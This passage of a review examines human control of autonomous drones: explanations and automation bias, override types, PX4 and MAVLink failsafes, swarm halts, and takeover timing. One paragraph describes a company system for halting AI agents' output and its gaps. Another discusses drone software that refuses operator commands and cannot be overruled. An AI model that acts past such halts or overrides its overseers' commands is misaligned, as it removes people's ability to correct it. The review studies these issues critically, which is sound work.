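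Each worker watched one of five recorded simulations, chosen at random, and each expert watched all five. The clips lasted about 90 seconds. The researchers froze the video after a drone explained its behaviour and asked the viewers what was happening. Every clip showed some form of explanation without the viewer requesting it.

When a single drone correctly reported mist, every viewer understood what it was doing and why. In two other clips, one drone correctly detected a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. One of these clips showed only a few words of explanation beside each drone, and the other also showed the full explanation box. Of the workers who saw only the brief explanations, 64% were aware of both events and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who also saw the full box.

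If the workers were spread evenly over the five clips, about 16 people saw each one, so that difference of 16 percentage points amounts to only two or three people. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report no significance test. Still, the result fits the viewers' written comments. Their most frequent complaint, which the experts also made, was that things happened too fast. One expert had time to read the details for only one of the drones.

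People seem to have followed one event and missed the other, and the detailed version may have drawn their attention to the wrong one. In that clip, 87% of the workers noticed the false mist report, but only 25% recognised that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking a person. The 25% is hard to reconcile with the 48% who supposedly understood both responses, so it may reflect a stricter question. But if it is even roughly right, most viewers didn't notice that a drone searching for a missing person had found someone.

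The viewers also had trouble judging whether a drone was right. The workers answered multiple-choice questions about the conditions, the drone's speed and altitude, and whether its actions were appropriate. With a single event, they scored 62.5% on mission status when the drone was correct and 23% when it had mistaken an object for a person. Five of the seven experts also accepted the false detection. With two events, the workers scored 49% when both drones were correct. When one was wrong, they scored 39.5% with minimal explanations and 32% with detailed ones.

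Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment can't support their conclusion that explanations made automation bias worse, because no group watched the same mistakes without explanations. Many viewers might have believed the drone had found a person just from seeing it start to circle something on the ground. Another weakness in the comparison between 62.5% and 23% is that the correct drone was reacting to mist and the mistaken one to a supposed person, so the clips differed in more than whether the drone was right.

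Some of the mistakes may not have been automation bias. Of the 15 complaints that objects were hard to recognise in the video, ten were about the clip with the false person. In that clip, 81% of the workers looked at the video to check the drone's report or wrote that they wanted to. A viewer who can't identify a blurry shape has no evidence against the drone's report and may reasonably defer to the software. When there were two events, however, only about 20% of the workers reported viewing the video from both drones. Many did not check the false mist report, although they could have done so on the screen.

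### Catching the system's mistakes

An experiment to show whether explanations cause misplaced reliance needs a group that gets no explanations. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) included such a group. In the study, 57 people with experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. The participants recorded one verdict before using their interface and another afterwards.

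A third of the participants saw only the software's verdict. Another third could request explanations through a dashboard, which showed which measurements had contributed to an alert, what would have led to a different verdict, and how the verdict changed if they altered a value. The rest could ask for the same information in plain language, and a language model, Llama 3.1, ran the analysis and wrote a reply.

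| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Adopted its correct verdict after an initial mistake | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own correct verdict when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations raised accuracy, but most of the improvement could have come from people agreeing more often with software that was usually right. Someone who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading anything would have been right about 14 of them, or 70%. The conversation and dashboard groups did only slightly better than that. The group without explanations did worse than 70% because it rejected too many correct alerts.

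The figures for keeping a correct verdict are more worrying for human control, because they cover cases where the person started with the right answer and the software was wrong. In these cases, the person is supposed to be the safeguard. People kept their answer more than half the time without explanations, but only about one time in nine with the conversational interface. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suspected that explanations can increase misplaced reliance, and this experiment supports that suspicion better than their own does.

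People nevertheless rated the conversational interface slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness, trust and their own understanding. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes advice easier to accept, while a dashboard encourages people to inspect the data. That is plausible, but their statistical tests compare all three groups together, so they don't establish that the conversational interface was worse than the dashboard.

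Reviewing an alert after an incident also differs from supervising a flight. The participants had no drone at risk, and they had to judge technical measurements, whereas an operator supervising a drone over the river can often see whether there is mist. The researchers also chose the alerts so that the software's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, which made mistakes harder to spot than with well-calibrated software.

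Experiments on agent transparency, meaning how much an interface shows of an agent's plans, reasoning and uncertainty, are more encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports. With more transparency, people performed better and trusted the agent more.

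In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar task, in which people defended a base with several kinds of vehicle. At the lowest level of transparency, the agent showed a map and its proposed routes. At the next level it added its reasoning, and at the highest it also gave the uncertainties in its plans. People performed better and calibrated their trust better in the more transparent conditions.

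These results may not conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent made mistakes because it left out outside information, and participants who had that information could use the agent's reasoning to see what was missing. Suppose the river drone explains that it is heading for the north bank because the current is weaker there. An operator who has just heard on the radio that another team has already searched the north bank can see that the plan is wrong. The participants who reviewed cyberattack alerts saw only the same data as the software and were probably worse at reading it. No experiment has isolated this difference, but it suggests a narrower premise, that learning a system's reasons helps people judge its actions if they also know something the system doesn't.

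Stefik and colleagues tested whether explanations could teach users of COGLE, the system in which people choose between two delivery drones, to work out for themselves which drone was better for a mission. Users received the explanations after a decision, and these had only a small effect. The researchers concluded that explanations would be more useful before a decision. A good explanation of one mountain flight may not help users judge the next, where the terrain, the goal and the risks are all different.

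There is little evidence from drone operators. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recruited seven people with drone experience, Mualla and colleagues relied on students and online volunteers, and Nguyen and colleagues selected people for their knowledge of AI. The participants watched simulations or reviewed alerts, and none was responsible for a drone in the air. A professional who flies the same system every week might learn which of its explanations to doubt, or might stop reading them after seeing a thousand correct reports of mist.

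### How much to show

More information doesn't reliably make an explanation better. Bhaskara's (2017) review for Australia's defence research agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, compared five studies of transparency. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved people's performance, but adding information sometimes made it worse. Performance fell in two papers by a group that has studied how the amount of information affects complacency. A later report by Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, examines that effect.

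Showing people an agent's uncertainty produced particularly uneven results. Bhaskara reports that Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the agent showed its uncertainty. In a study of a robot that accompanies infantry, trust rose when the robot showed its reasoning, but not when it also showed its uncertainty. People's situational awareness improved when they saw the robot's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but this improvement disappeared when the robot also showed its uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, also reports that trust stopped rising once uncertainty was added.

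An accurate account of uncertainty should make an operator trust a good plan more and a weak plan less. These effects can cancel out in an average, so a mixed effect on trust isn't necessarily a fault. Explanations should be judged by whether trust moved in the right direction for each plan, which a single rating at the end of an experiment can't show.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) take a more favourable view in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*. They developed the model behind many of these interfaces, which builds on Endsley's three levels of situational awareness to specify what an agent should tell its operator. Their review concludes that the model remains effective for building shared understanding and calibrating trust, whereas Bhaskara finds the evidence unclear on how much information to show and what kind. Both can be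 right, since the model may list the correct kinds of information without specifying how much to show.

Transparency seems to add little to perceived workload, at least in these laboratory tasks. Mercado and colleagues found no increase, and Stowers and colleagues found no significant one. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, detected no difference in workload, although transparency did affect situational awareness and trust. Results for response time were mixed. It didn't rise for Mercado and colleagues, but it did for Stowers and colleagues, probably because people had more to read. A short delay matters little when planning a route but may matter a great deal when a drone is about to hit a cable.

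In the DroneResponse study, the number and kind of events affected workload more than the length of the explanations did. Workers rated their workload on a standard questionnaire with a maximum score of 100. The median ratings for the two clips with one event were 66 and 72.5. With two events, one of them false, the median was 86 under minimal explanations and 84.5 under detailed ones. It was only 74 in a clip with two correctly reported events that workers could follow without switching to the video. Shorter text may have helped workers understand the situation, but it didn't make the task feel easier. The effort seems to have come from moving between the map and several video feeds while the drones kept flying.

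Filters are meant to reduce this load by choosing which explanations to show. The adaptive filter of Mualla and colleagues uses three thresholds for the number of explanations. Above the lowest, it replaces contrastive explanations with plain ones; above the middle one, it shows fewer explanations; above the highest, it does both. This is a sensible way to limit reading, but at the busiest moments it removes the comparison with what the operator expected, just when the operator has the least time to work it out alone.

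The minimal clip in the DroneResponse study tested Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's rule of leaving out the detailed box when a drone is confident. Its better result supports showing less text, but it doesn't show that confidence is the right basis for choosing what to leave out, because any rule that removed the same boxes would have produced the same screen.

How well a confidence filter works depends on how often the drones are confident and wrong. In an invented example, four drones make 200 reports during a search, 160 of them above the confidence threshold. If 4 of the 160 confident reports and 12 of the 40 uncertain ones are wrong, the filter removes 80% of the boxes and still gives the operator details for 12 of the 16 errors. If the sun then comes out and the drones mistake glare for mist, 32 of the confident reports might be wrong instead of 4. The operator would still see 40 boxes,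 but they would cover only 12 of the 44 errors, and nothing on the screen would show that the filter now misses most of the errors.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang later recommend giving priority to actions that could jeopardise the mission. They also suggest a limit of four pieces of information, because viewers correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there were. The viewers watched one unfamiliar screen for 90 seconds, so four is a reasonable starting point for a design but hardly a fixed limit for trained operators.

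### Short explanations that people can check

A defender of explanations could argue that these experiments mostly tested bad ones, since long text overwhelms people and a fluent summary hides the data. A short explanation beside the evidence, such as "mist, flying lower" next to the camera image, would let the operator check the drone's reason against the view of the river. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang similarly suggest that when a drone acts on a doubtful detection, the explanation should encourage the operator to inspect the video and confirm or reject the detection. They expect this to work better than a confidence score.

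This is a good idea, but it is a hypothesis that the study's clips didn't test. The video frames were part of the detailed box, so people who got the selected evidence also got the long text. People who got the short text had to find the right video feed on the other side of the screen. Nobody saw a short explanation with the relevant image attached, the version that ought to do best.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern. People who used the dashboard, which kept them closer to the measurements, held on to a correct verdict 29% of the time, compared with 11% for people who read a written answer. But both groups did worse on this measure than people who got no explanation. Giving people access to evidence evidently doesn't guarantee that they will use it or be able to interpret it. A drone operator might do better, because an image of a river is much easier to check than a list of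 network measurements.

The choice of evidence in an explanation can also bias the operator. Some viewers in the DroneResponse study looked at the pictures in the explanation box instead of the live video. If the software selects the frame in which a floating log looks most like a swimmer, an operator who checks only that frame will tend to agree that it is a swimmer. The live feed, or a few frames from before and after the detection, would be a fairer way to check the detection.

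Nguyen and colleagues propose going further, with an interface that makes people pause and think before they decide, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing. The operator might have to say whether the image shows mist before seeing the drone's conclusion, and would then have an independent judgement to compare with it. This would take time and attention for every report, including the great majority that are correct, so a designer would have to reserve it for decisions with serious consequences.

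The experiments give little support for the idea that explanations on request have this effect naturally because someone who asks a question is already thinking about the answer. Both of Nguyen and colleagues' interfaces gave explanations on request, and their users still abandoned most of their correct verdicts when the software was wrong. However, the researchers had told these users to investigate every alert. An operator who asks for an explanation because a descent looks wrong may be more sceptical from the start.

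The strongest result for pushing information involved a simple request for human control. In one DroneResponse clip, a drone had a mechanical failure, and the screen replaced its status with a message that it needed human control, beside a blinking picture of a handheld controller. Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken manual control. They only had to notice the request and didn't have to judge whether the reason for it was sound.

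These studies don't show whether operators do better when they ask for an explanation or when the system gives one automatically. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed explanations automatically in every clip, while Nguyen and colleagues made both of theirs available on request, and the tasks were too different to compare. A direct test would give operators the same drones, the same errors and the same wording. One group would see each explanation automatically, another would have to ask for it, and a third would get none. The researchers would need to count the errors each group caught, the correct actions it wrongly stopped, and the errors that nobody in the on-request group thought to ask about.

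## What an override is and how a drone carries it out

An operator who correctly concludes that a drone is reacting to glare still has to override its decision. Some overrides are halts, which end the current action and put the drone into a safe state such as hovering, returning to base or landing. Others let the mission continue under new instructions or, in a takeover, let the operator steer. Control therefore depends on which commands the operator has and what the drone does after each one, as well as on the operator's judgment.

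### Kinds of override

The table runs roughly from refusing a single action to ending the flight.

| Override | What the drone does next | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of a planned action | Continues its current action | The current action is the dangerous one |
| Pause | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings | The battery is low, or the drone is in something's way |
| Change of plan or permission | Continues under new instructions | The software that has to follow them is faulty |
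| Return to base | Flies to a stored home position | There are obstacles on the way, or the base has moved |
| Immediate landing | Descends where it is | There is water, traffic or a crowd below |
| Takeover | Follows the operator's steering | The operator can't see where it is going, or the link is slow |
| Cutting the motors | Falls | Almost always, unless further flight is more dangerous than a fall |

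A veto is most dependable on a drone that waits for approval, because the drone then doesn't act if no approval arrives, even if the radio has failed. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, tested this arrangement in a simulation of two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast. The software could send a drone after an intruder only if a simulated supervisor authorised it. The supervisor refused in 20 runs, and no drone set off, although the software confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run. Refusal also worked in all ten runs in which the researchers forged sensor readings of a nonexistent intruder. It couldn't stop a forged mission order sent straight to the software that assigns tasks, because that order bypassed the supervisor.

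A drone that hovers on rotors keeps using power while paused. If it has nine minutes of battery left and needs five to get home, plus one in reserve, the operator can pause it for three minutes. The open-source autopilot PX4 can make this comparison in flight. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a setting that sends the drone home when its estimated remaining flight time falls to the time it needs for the return. The estimate often depends on a battery capacity that someone has to enter beforehand. Without an estimate, this safeguard never triggers and the operator gets no warning. The drone then relies on fixed battery percentages, which don't account for its distance from home.

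Changing the plan or the drone's permissions usually disrupts the mission least. Over the river, the operator could send the drone back up to 30 metres. But if the classifier kept reporting mist, the drone would soon descend again, so the operator would also have to withdraw the drone's permission to change altitude on its own.

Returning to base and landing both end the search, and either can lose the drone. If the team launched it from a rescue boat that has since moved, the stored home position may be open water. Landing immediately would put the drone in the river.

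A takeover suits problems that no preset manoeuvre fits, such as a drone drifting towards a cable that its sensors can't detect. It also demands the most from the operator, who has to know which way the drone is facing and needs a fast, continuous link. If the signal from the control sticks fails, a drone running PX4 keeps following the last stick position until a timeout expires, so an interrupted takeover can carry it further in the wrong direction.

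Cutting the motors is the fastest way to end a flight and the hardest to reverse. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at 30 metres hits the ground after √(2 × 30 / 9.8), or about 2.5 seconds, at 24 metres per second. PX4 lets the operator reverse the kill switch within five seconds, but this drone would crash in about half that time. Cutting the motors is more useful when the drone is still on the ground and someone may have a hand near the propellers.

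Flight termination is a form of override for emergencies in the air. According to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, the autopilot turns off all its controllers and sets its outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute. The operator can't cancel this once it has begun. A parachute slows the fall, but PX4's *Parachute* warns that the drone may still cause harm. Flight termination is reasonable when a drone is flying towards a crowd and ignores every other command.

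### From the button to the motors

When the operator presses "hold", the ground station creates a message addressed to a particular drone. Many small drones use the MAVLink format for these messages. With four drones on the screen, the operator can easily select the wrong one, and the later steps will then work correctly but halt the wrong drone.

The message travels by radio, so the autopilot needs a way to tell whether it came from the operator. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes a signature based on a 32-byte secret key, which both the ground station and the autopilot store:

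signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + message + timestamp)

The standard function SHA-256 turns any data into a 256-bit number, which nobody can feasibly predict without knowing all of the data. The autopilot repeats the calculation and compares the results. A random guess has one chance in 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, of matching. Timestamps must also keep increasing, so an attacker can't record a genuine command and resend it later.

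But signing is optional. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the autopilot skips it if nobody has loaded a key. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* points out that without signing or encryption, the autopilot can't tell the operator's ground station from an unauthorised sender. A stranger could therefore halt the drone or cancel the operator's halt. Authentication can also block a legitimate command, though. A colleague who grabs a spare tablet in an emergency can't stop the drone with it unless the team has already loaded the key onto it.

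Once the autopilot has accepted the message, its mode logic checks whether the drone can do what the operator wants. A flight mode is a set of rules for a task, such as following a route, holding position or landing. Most halts are changes of mode, and some modes need information the drone may not have. For example, a drone can't hold its position if it doesn't have an estimate of where it is. If a drone running PX4 loses its position estimate during autonomous flight, it tries to return, then to land, and finally just to descend, depending on what its sensors can still measure.

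The mode logic also ignores some commands on purpose. Many handheld controllers have an arm/disarm switch, which starts and stops the motors. In autonomous modes, PX4 ignores this switch until the drone has landed, to prevent an accidental crash. The kill switch still works in these modes. Operators need to know the difference before they fly, because someone in a hurry could easily reach for the wrong switch.

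After a change to hold mode, the flight controller sets a target position and compares it with the drone's measured position and speed. It tilts the drone backwards to brake and calculates how much thrust each motor should produce, repeating this many times a second. Electronic speed controllers then adjust the motors. The drone travels some distance before it stops:

distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Here v is the drone's speed, t is the delay between the button press and the start of braking, and a is the braking deceleration. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the drone travels 5 metres before it starts to brake and another 12.5 while braking. It also travels some distance while the operator reacts, before the button press. PX4's guidance on safety margins near a virtual boundary uses the braking part of the formula, v²/2a,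 and recommends a larger margin to allow for tailwinds and position errors.

A halt also depends on every program in the chain obeying it. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, each vehicle had a safety board that could veto a dangerous command, for example when a drone came within 10 metres of a building. At first, the board sent its veto to the program steering the drone. The researchers then tampered with this program so that it steered the drone towards a building and ignored vetoes. The drone hit the building at almost 5 metres per second in all ten runs.

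The researchers then put a separate gate between the steering program and the autopilot, which let through only commands that the board had approved. With the same board and rules, the drone now stopped about 6 metres from the building in all ten runs. An operator's stop button has the same weakness as the design without the gate if it only sends a request to the software that the operator is trying to stop. The gate in the simulation was software running on the same computer as everything else, so the experiment supports the placement of the gate but can't show that it would survive an attack on the whole computer. To protect against such an attack, Borghoff and colleagues want separate hardware between the flight controller and the motors.

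### Losing the link

An operator can't send a halt command over a link that has failed, whether a hill is blocking the signal or someone is jamming it. The drone then has to follow instructions it already has. Someone must choose those instructions before take-off, which means predicting where the drone will be when the link fails and what will be underneath it.

No option is safe everywhere. If the drone over the river holds its position, the link may come back, but if it doesn't, the battery will run down. Returning is usually better, provided the drone first climbs high enough to clear the trees and the ridge. Landing where it is makes sense over an empty field but not over water. The drone could also keep searching, which might save the missing person's life, but nobody could stop it if its mist detector went wrong. A team might accept that risk over an uninhabited valley but have the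 drone return if it is flying near a town.

PX4 has separate settings for losing the handheld controller and losing the ground station, because a drone can lose one and keep the other. For most failures, it defaults to holding position for a set time before doing anything more drastic, so that the operator can notice and intervene. To intervene, the operator has to switch to another flight mode. Moving the control sticks, which is probably what a startled pilot would do, has no effect during the hold.

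The fixed-wing version of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, also distinguishes short from long signal losses. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes one action after a short timeout and another after a longer one, so a plane could circle for a while and then fly home. If the operator moves the controller's mode switch while the signal is down, the plane enters the last selected mode once the signal returns, which may surprise an operator who tried several.

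When several things go wrong at once, the autopilot needs an order of priority. PX4 ranks its responses, from least to most severe, as a warning, holding position, returning, landing, stopping the motors and flight termination. If two problems call for different responses, the drone takes the more severe one. For example, a drone flying home because of a lost link will land at once if its battery reaches the emergency level and the team has chosen landing for that case. This is sensible over land, since the drone might otherwise fall. Over the river, the drone might have reached the bank with the power it used to descend, but the ranking does not depend on what is below.

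Preset behaviour can also fail when the drone needs it, as it did on the Navy's Fire Scout in 2010. Teams can find some of these faults by switching off the controller on the ground and checking that the right mode appears. ArduPilot recommends this test, and PX4 offers a simulation in which users can trigger several failures together.

### Halting a swarm

Halting one drone in a swarm may not stop its task. If the coordinating software gives each task to the nearest available drone, it may then send another drone to the same place. An operator who objects to the task itself has to cancel it for the whole swarm.

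A command to halt every drone also has to reach every drone. If each of 20 drones has an independent 99% chance of receiving a message, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Repeating the message until every drone acknowledges it would normally fix this, but the failures may not be independent, because several drones can be behind the same ridge. The operator's screen needs to show which drones have stopped, because it could otherwise display "halt sent" while three are still flying.

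Drones that stop can endanger each other. If two drones are flying in line at 10 metres per second, 10 metres apart, and brake at the same rate, a one-second delay in the rear drone receiving the halt command is enough to close the whole gap. Sending them all home creates other conflicts, because their routes converge on the same place. A safe state for a swarm therefore has to include enough space between the drones, for instance by giving each a different return altitude and landing time.

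Borghoff and colleagues saw a related failure in an early version of their software. The software kept reissuing the same interception as a new mission and assigning it to whichever drone was then nearest. Both drones flew to the same point and collided. Their safety boards were working, but each drone's distance sensor pointed straight ahead, and the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. After the impact, one of the boards' rules triggered an order to hold position, which couldn't right a drone that had flipped over. The researchers fixed the fault by assigning each target only once.

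A shared fault can also halt a whole swarm unintentionally. In another early version, the safety boards and the sensors used different clocks, so every sensor reading looked out of date and the boards vetoed every command. The researchers later reproduced this by holding a board's clock at zero, and the vehicle stayed grounded in all ten runs although its sensors were working. When they instead froze the clock at a plausible time and the sensors stopped reporting, the board continued to treat their last readings as current. Borghoff and colleagues recommend giving each board its own timer that an attacker can't alter.

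Permissions that expire can stop a swarm without anyone having to contact it. In the coastal simulation, a mission lapsed after ten seconds unless the software renewed it. A drone that had lost its intruder held its position until the mission expired, then flew back. Expiry also limits how long people have to decide. When the supervisor took 20 seconds to authorise an interception, no mission started in any of the 20 runs, because the evidence had expired after about 18.5 seconds. Borghoff and colleagues tested vetoes on individual vehicles but not a command to halt all of them together, so their results don't show how well a fleet-wide halt would work.

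Companies that run large numbers of AI agents have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which models produce output on the company's research computers. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself fails. Stopping by default would be dangerous for many aircraft, but a paused software agent doesn't fall or drain a battery. An agent can still send many commands in 35 seconds, and stopping its output doesn't undo them or end programs it has already started elsewhere. Sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, can limit the damage, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes keeping research models in them.

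### When the operator and the machine disagree

Operators sometimes give bad commands, so designers have to decide whether the operator's decision or the machine's prevails. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) argue that automation should defer to people and let them take full control, because people are responsible for the outcome.

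Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software reacted to false readings from a single sensor and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to regain control. Two aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. Pilots could override MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again a few seconds later. A separate pair of switches cut power to the motor that MCAS used, but with the aircraft already pitching down, the crew first had to work out that this was the system to disconnect.

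Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot when a crash is imminent. It monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground and, when needed, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which a pilot who has passed out or become disoriented can't do. The system entered service in 2014 and had saved 13 pilots by 2023.

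If the person always prevailed over the machine, the 737 MAX pilots would have been better able to counter MCAS, but some of the F-16 pilots saved by Auto GCAS would have died. The two systems differ in when they may intervene. MCAS could act repeatedly on one bad reading while the pilots were conscious and resisting. Auto GCAS waits until after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, so it should rarely contradict a pilot who is in control. Its requirements, in order, are to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Ranking collision prevention last, even though it is the system's purpose, makes sense for a machine that can take control from the pilot.

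Pilots can also turn Auto GCAS off. In a study that Hobbs and Li cite, one pilot thought a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to do this. The override protects pilots from a faulty system, but a few false alarms could also lead them to turn off a good system and lose its protection.

Small drones could soon have a more intrusive check. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that treats an operator's spoken words, gestures and button presses as requests. If the operator tells a drone to go left, the software estimates how likely it is that it interpreted the request correctly, plans a move of at most one metre, and checks the path against the terrain, other drones and the drone's own limits. It shortens an unsafe path until it is safe, or refuses the request if no safe version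 exists. It keeps checking during the move and stops the drone if a danger appears.

This would prevent some accidents, since an operator may not see the slope behind a drone or may confuse the drone's left with their own. To avoid that confusion, Nelson and colleagues keep the drone facing the operator and interpret directions from the operator's point of view. Like Auto GCAS, the drone's software compares a person's commands with physical limits. But Auto GCAS intervenes only at the last moment, whereas the drone's software checks every request. It also refuses a request if its estimates of its own position, the terrain or the positions of nearby drones are too uncertain.

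An override takes precedence over the drone's own decision, so a request that the drone can refuse isn't an override. This matters most when the drone is wrong about its surroundings. If its map shows a cliff to its left where there is only air, it will refuse to move left even if the operator can see that the way is clear. Nelson and colleagues describe no way to make the drone carry out a command it has refused. A refusal often does little harm, since the drone can hover, but hovering is the wrong response if a rescue helicopter is about to fly through the same spot.

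The software should accept "stop" on weaker evidence than "go left", because a missed stop can destroy the drone or injure somebody, while an unnecessary one usually wastes only a few seconds. The prototype partly does this by checking for "stop" before it checks for directions. However, it discards any speech that it can't match to a known phrase, so a shout partly drowned out by the rotors might have no effect. A physical stop button would avoid the need for speech recognition.

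For other commands, a check can leave the operator in control if the operator can overrule it with a more deliberate action. For example, the development version of PX4 can make a drone hold its position when it comes too close to a virtual boundary. The operator can then take over by switching to another mode, although a harsher response may follow if the drone crosses the boundary. The system in the prototype could similarly reject a command once, report which check had failed, and carry it out if the operator confirmed it with a guarded switch. Before confirming, the operator could judge whether "cliff 2 metres to the left" was true. The system could still reasonably block some commands completely, such as flying into a group of people, but this would reduce the operator's control.

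Nelson and colleagues have tested their prototype only in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone, where it halted or limited moves towards obstacles. They had not yet accounted for wind, satellite positioning errors or delays on the link. They also did not measure how often the checks would refuse a command the operator was right to give, which is needed to weigh the accidents prevented against the control lost.

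## Can a person use the override in time?

The second premise of the case for human control is that a person controls a system if they can judge its actions and stop it. This holds only if the person can finish intervening before the harm occurs, because a command can't change what happens before it takes effect. A drone, for example, can carry out every command it receives and still hit a cable because a command came too late.

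### From noticing to stopping

An intervention has five stages. The operator notices that something may be wrong, understands what it is and decides what to do. The command then travels to the vehicle, and the vehicle stops. In an invented example, a drone is flying along the river at 15 metres per second towards a cable that its sensors can't detect. The table compares an operator who recognises the danger at a glance with one who first spends five seconds reading the drone's explanation of its route.

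| Stage | Operator acts at once | Operator reads the explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 s, 45 m | 3 s, 45 m |
| Understanding | No extra time | 5 s, 75 m |
| Deciding | 2 s, 30 m | 2 s, 30 m |
| Transmitting | 0.5 s, 7.5 m | 0.5 s, 7.5 m |
| Stopping, at 5 m/s² | 3 s, 22.5 m | 3 s, 22.5 m |
| Total | 8.5 s, 105 m | 13.5 s, 180 m |

If the cable is 150 metres ahead when it first appears on the video, an operator who acts at once stops the drone with 45 metres to spare. If the operator reads the explanation first, the drone reaches the cable before it begins to brake. The drone covers most of its stopping distance while the operator is thinking. Doubling the braking force would shorten that distance by about 11 metres, while deciding one second sooner would shorten it by 15.

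Reading an explanation therefore takes up time the operator needs for the override, unless the explanation comes early. If the drone had announced its route half a minute earlier, the operator could have read about it without using up any of the stopping distance, and might have looked for cables sooner. The operator could also stop the drone first and ask for its reasons afterwards. This works well for a drone that can hover safely, but an operator who stops it on suspicion will sometimes do so unnecessarily.

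### How long people take

Most of the timing evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a warning, or from the dangerous event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times reported ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had no reason to hurry.

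Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than drivers who weren't. In a few studies, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual warning, which matters for operators who may be looking at a different drone. Drivers also took longer when they had more time available, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one.

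Takeovers on real roads can be quicker. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles, one of which covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Each manufacturer's average was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably test drivers already watching the road, and they may have had little to do except brake.

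A drone operator may need longer than these figures suggest, so the five seconds allowed for noticing and deciding in the invented example may not be generous. A driver sits in the vehicle, watches one road and usually gets a warning, while a drone operator may have to notice a silent mistake on one of four video feeds. Some people also take longer than the average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84, so some of them must have needed more than six. If the drone's operator took ten seconds to notice the cable instead of three, the stopping distance would double to 210 metres.

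A quick takeover can also be a poor one. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 129-study analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete when the driver first deliberately turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake by more than 10%. A driver can do either before working out what is happening. In one experiment they cite, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds before the car reached its limit. Takeovers averaged between 2.1 and 3.5 seconds in every condition, yet the researchers recommended allowing 15 seconds. Other studies recommended as little as 5. The widely used figure of 7 seconds comes from an experiment in which drivers still had low situational awareness.

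Two experiments with drones suggest that circumstances affect people's decision to intervene more than their speed in doing so. In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026), participants watched an autonomous drone on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects real drone components to a simulated flight. They could trigger an emergency landing when the researchers disturbed the drone. Stronger disturbances significantly changed people's decisions to intervene, but reaction times did not differ notably. The study concludes that people have an implicit risk threshold and act when the drone seems to cross it.

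Andersson and Othman found a similar pattern in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. They showed 33 people videos of an unmanned ground vehicle with a drone scouting ahead of it. When the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, people were more likely to take manual control, but they didn't take significantly longer to decide. A sample of 33 could easily miss a half-second difference, and nobody in the experiment was responsible for a real vehicle.

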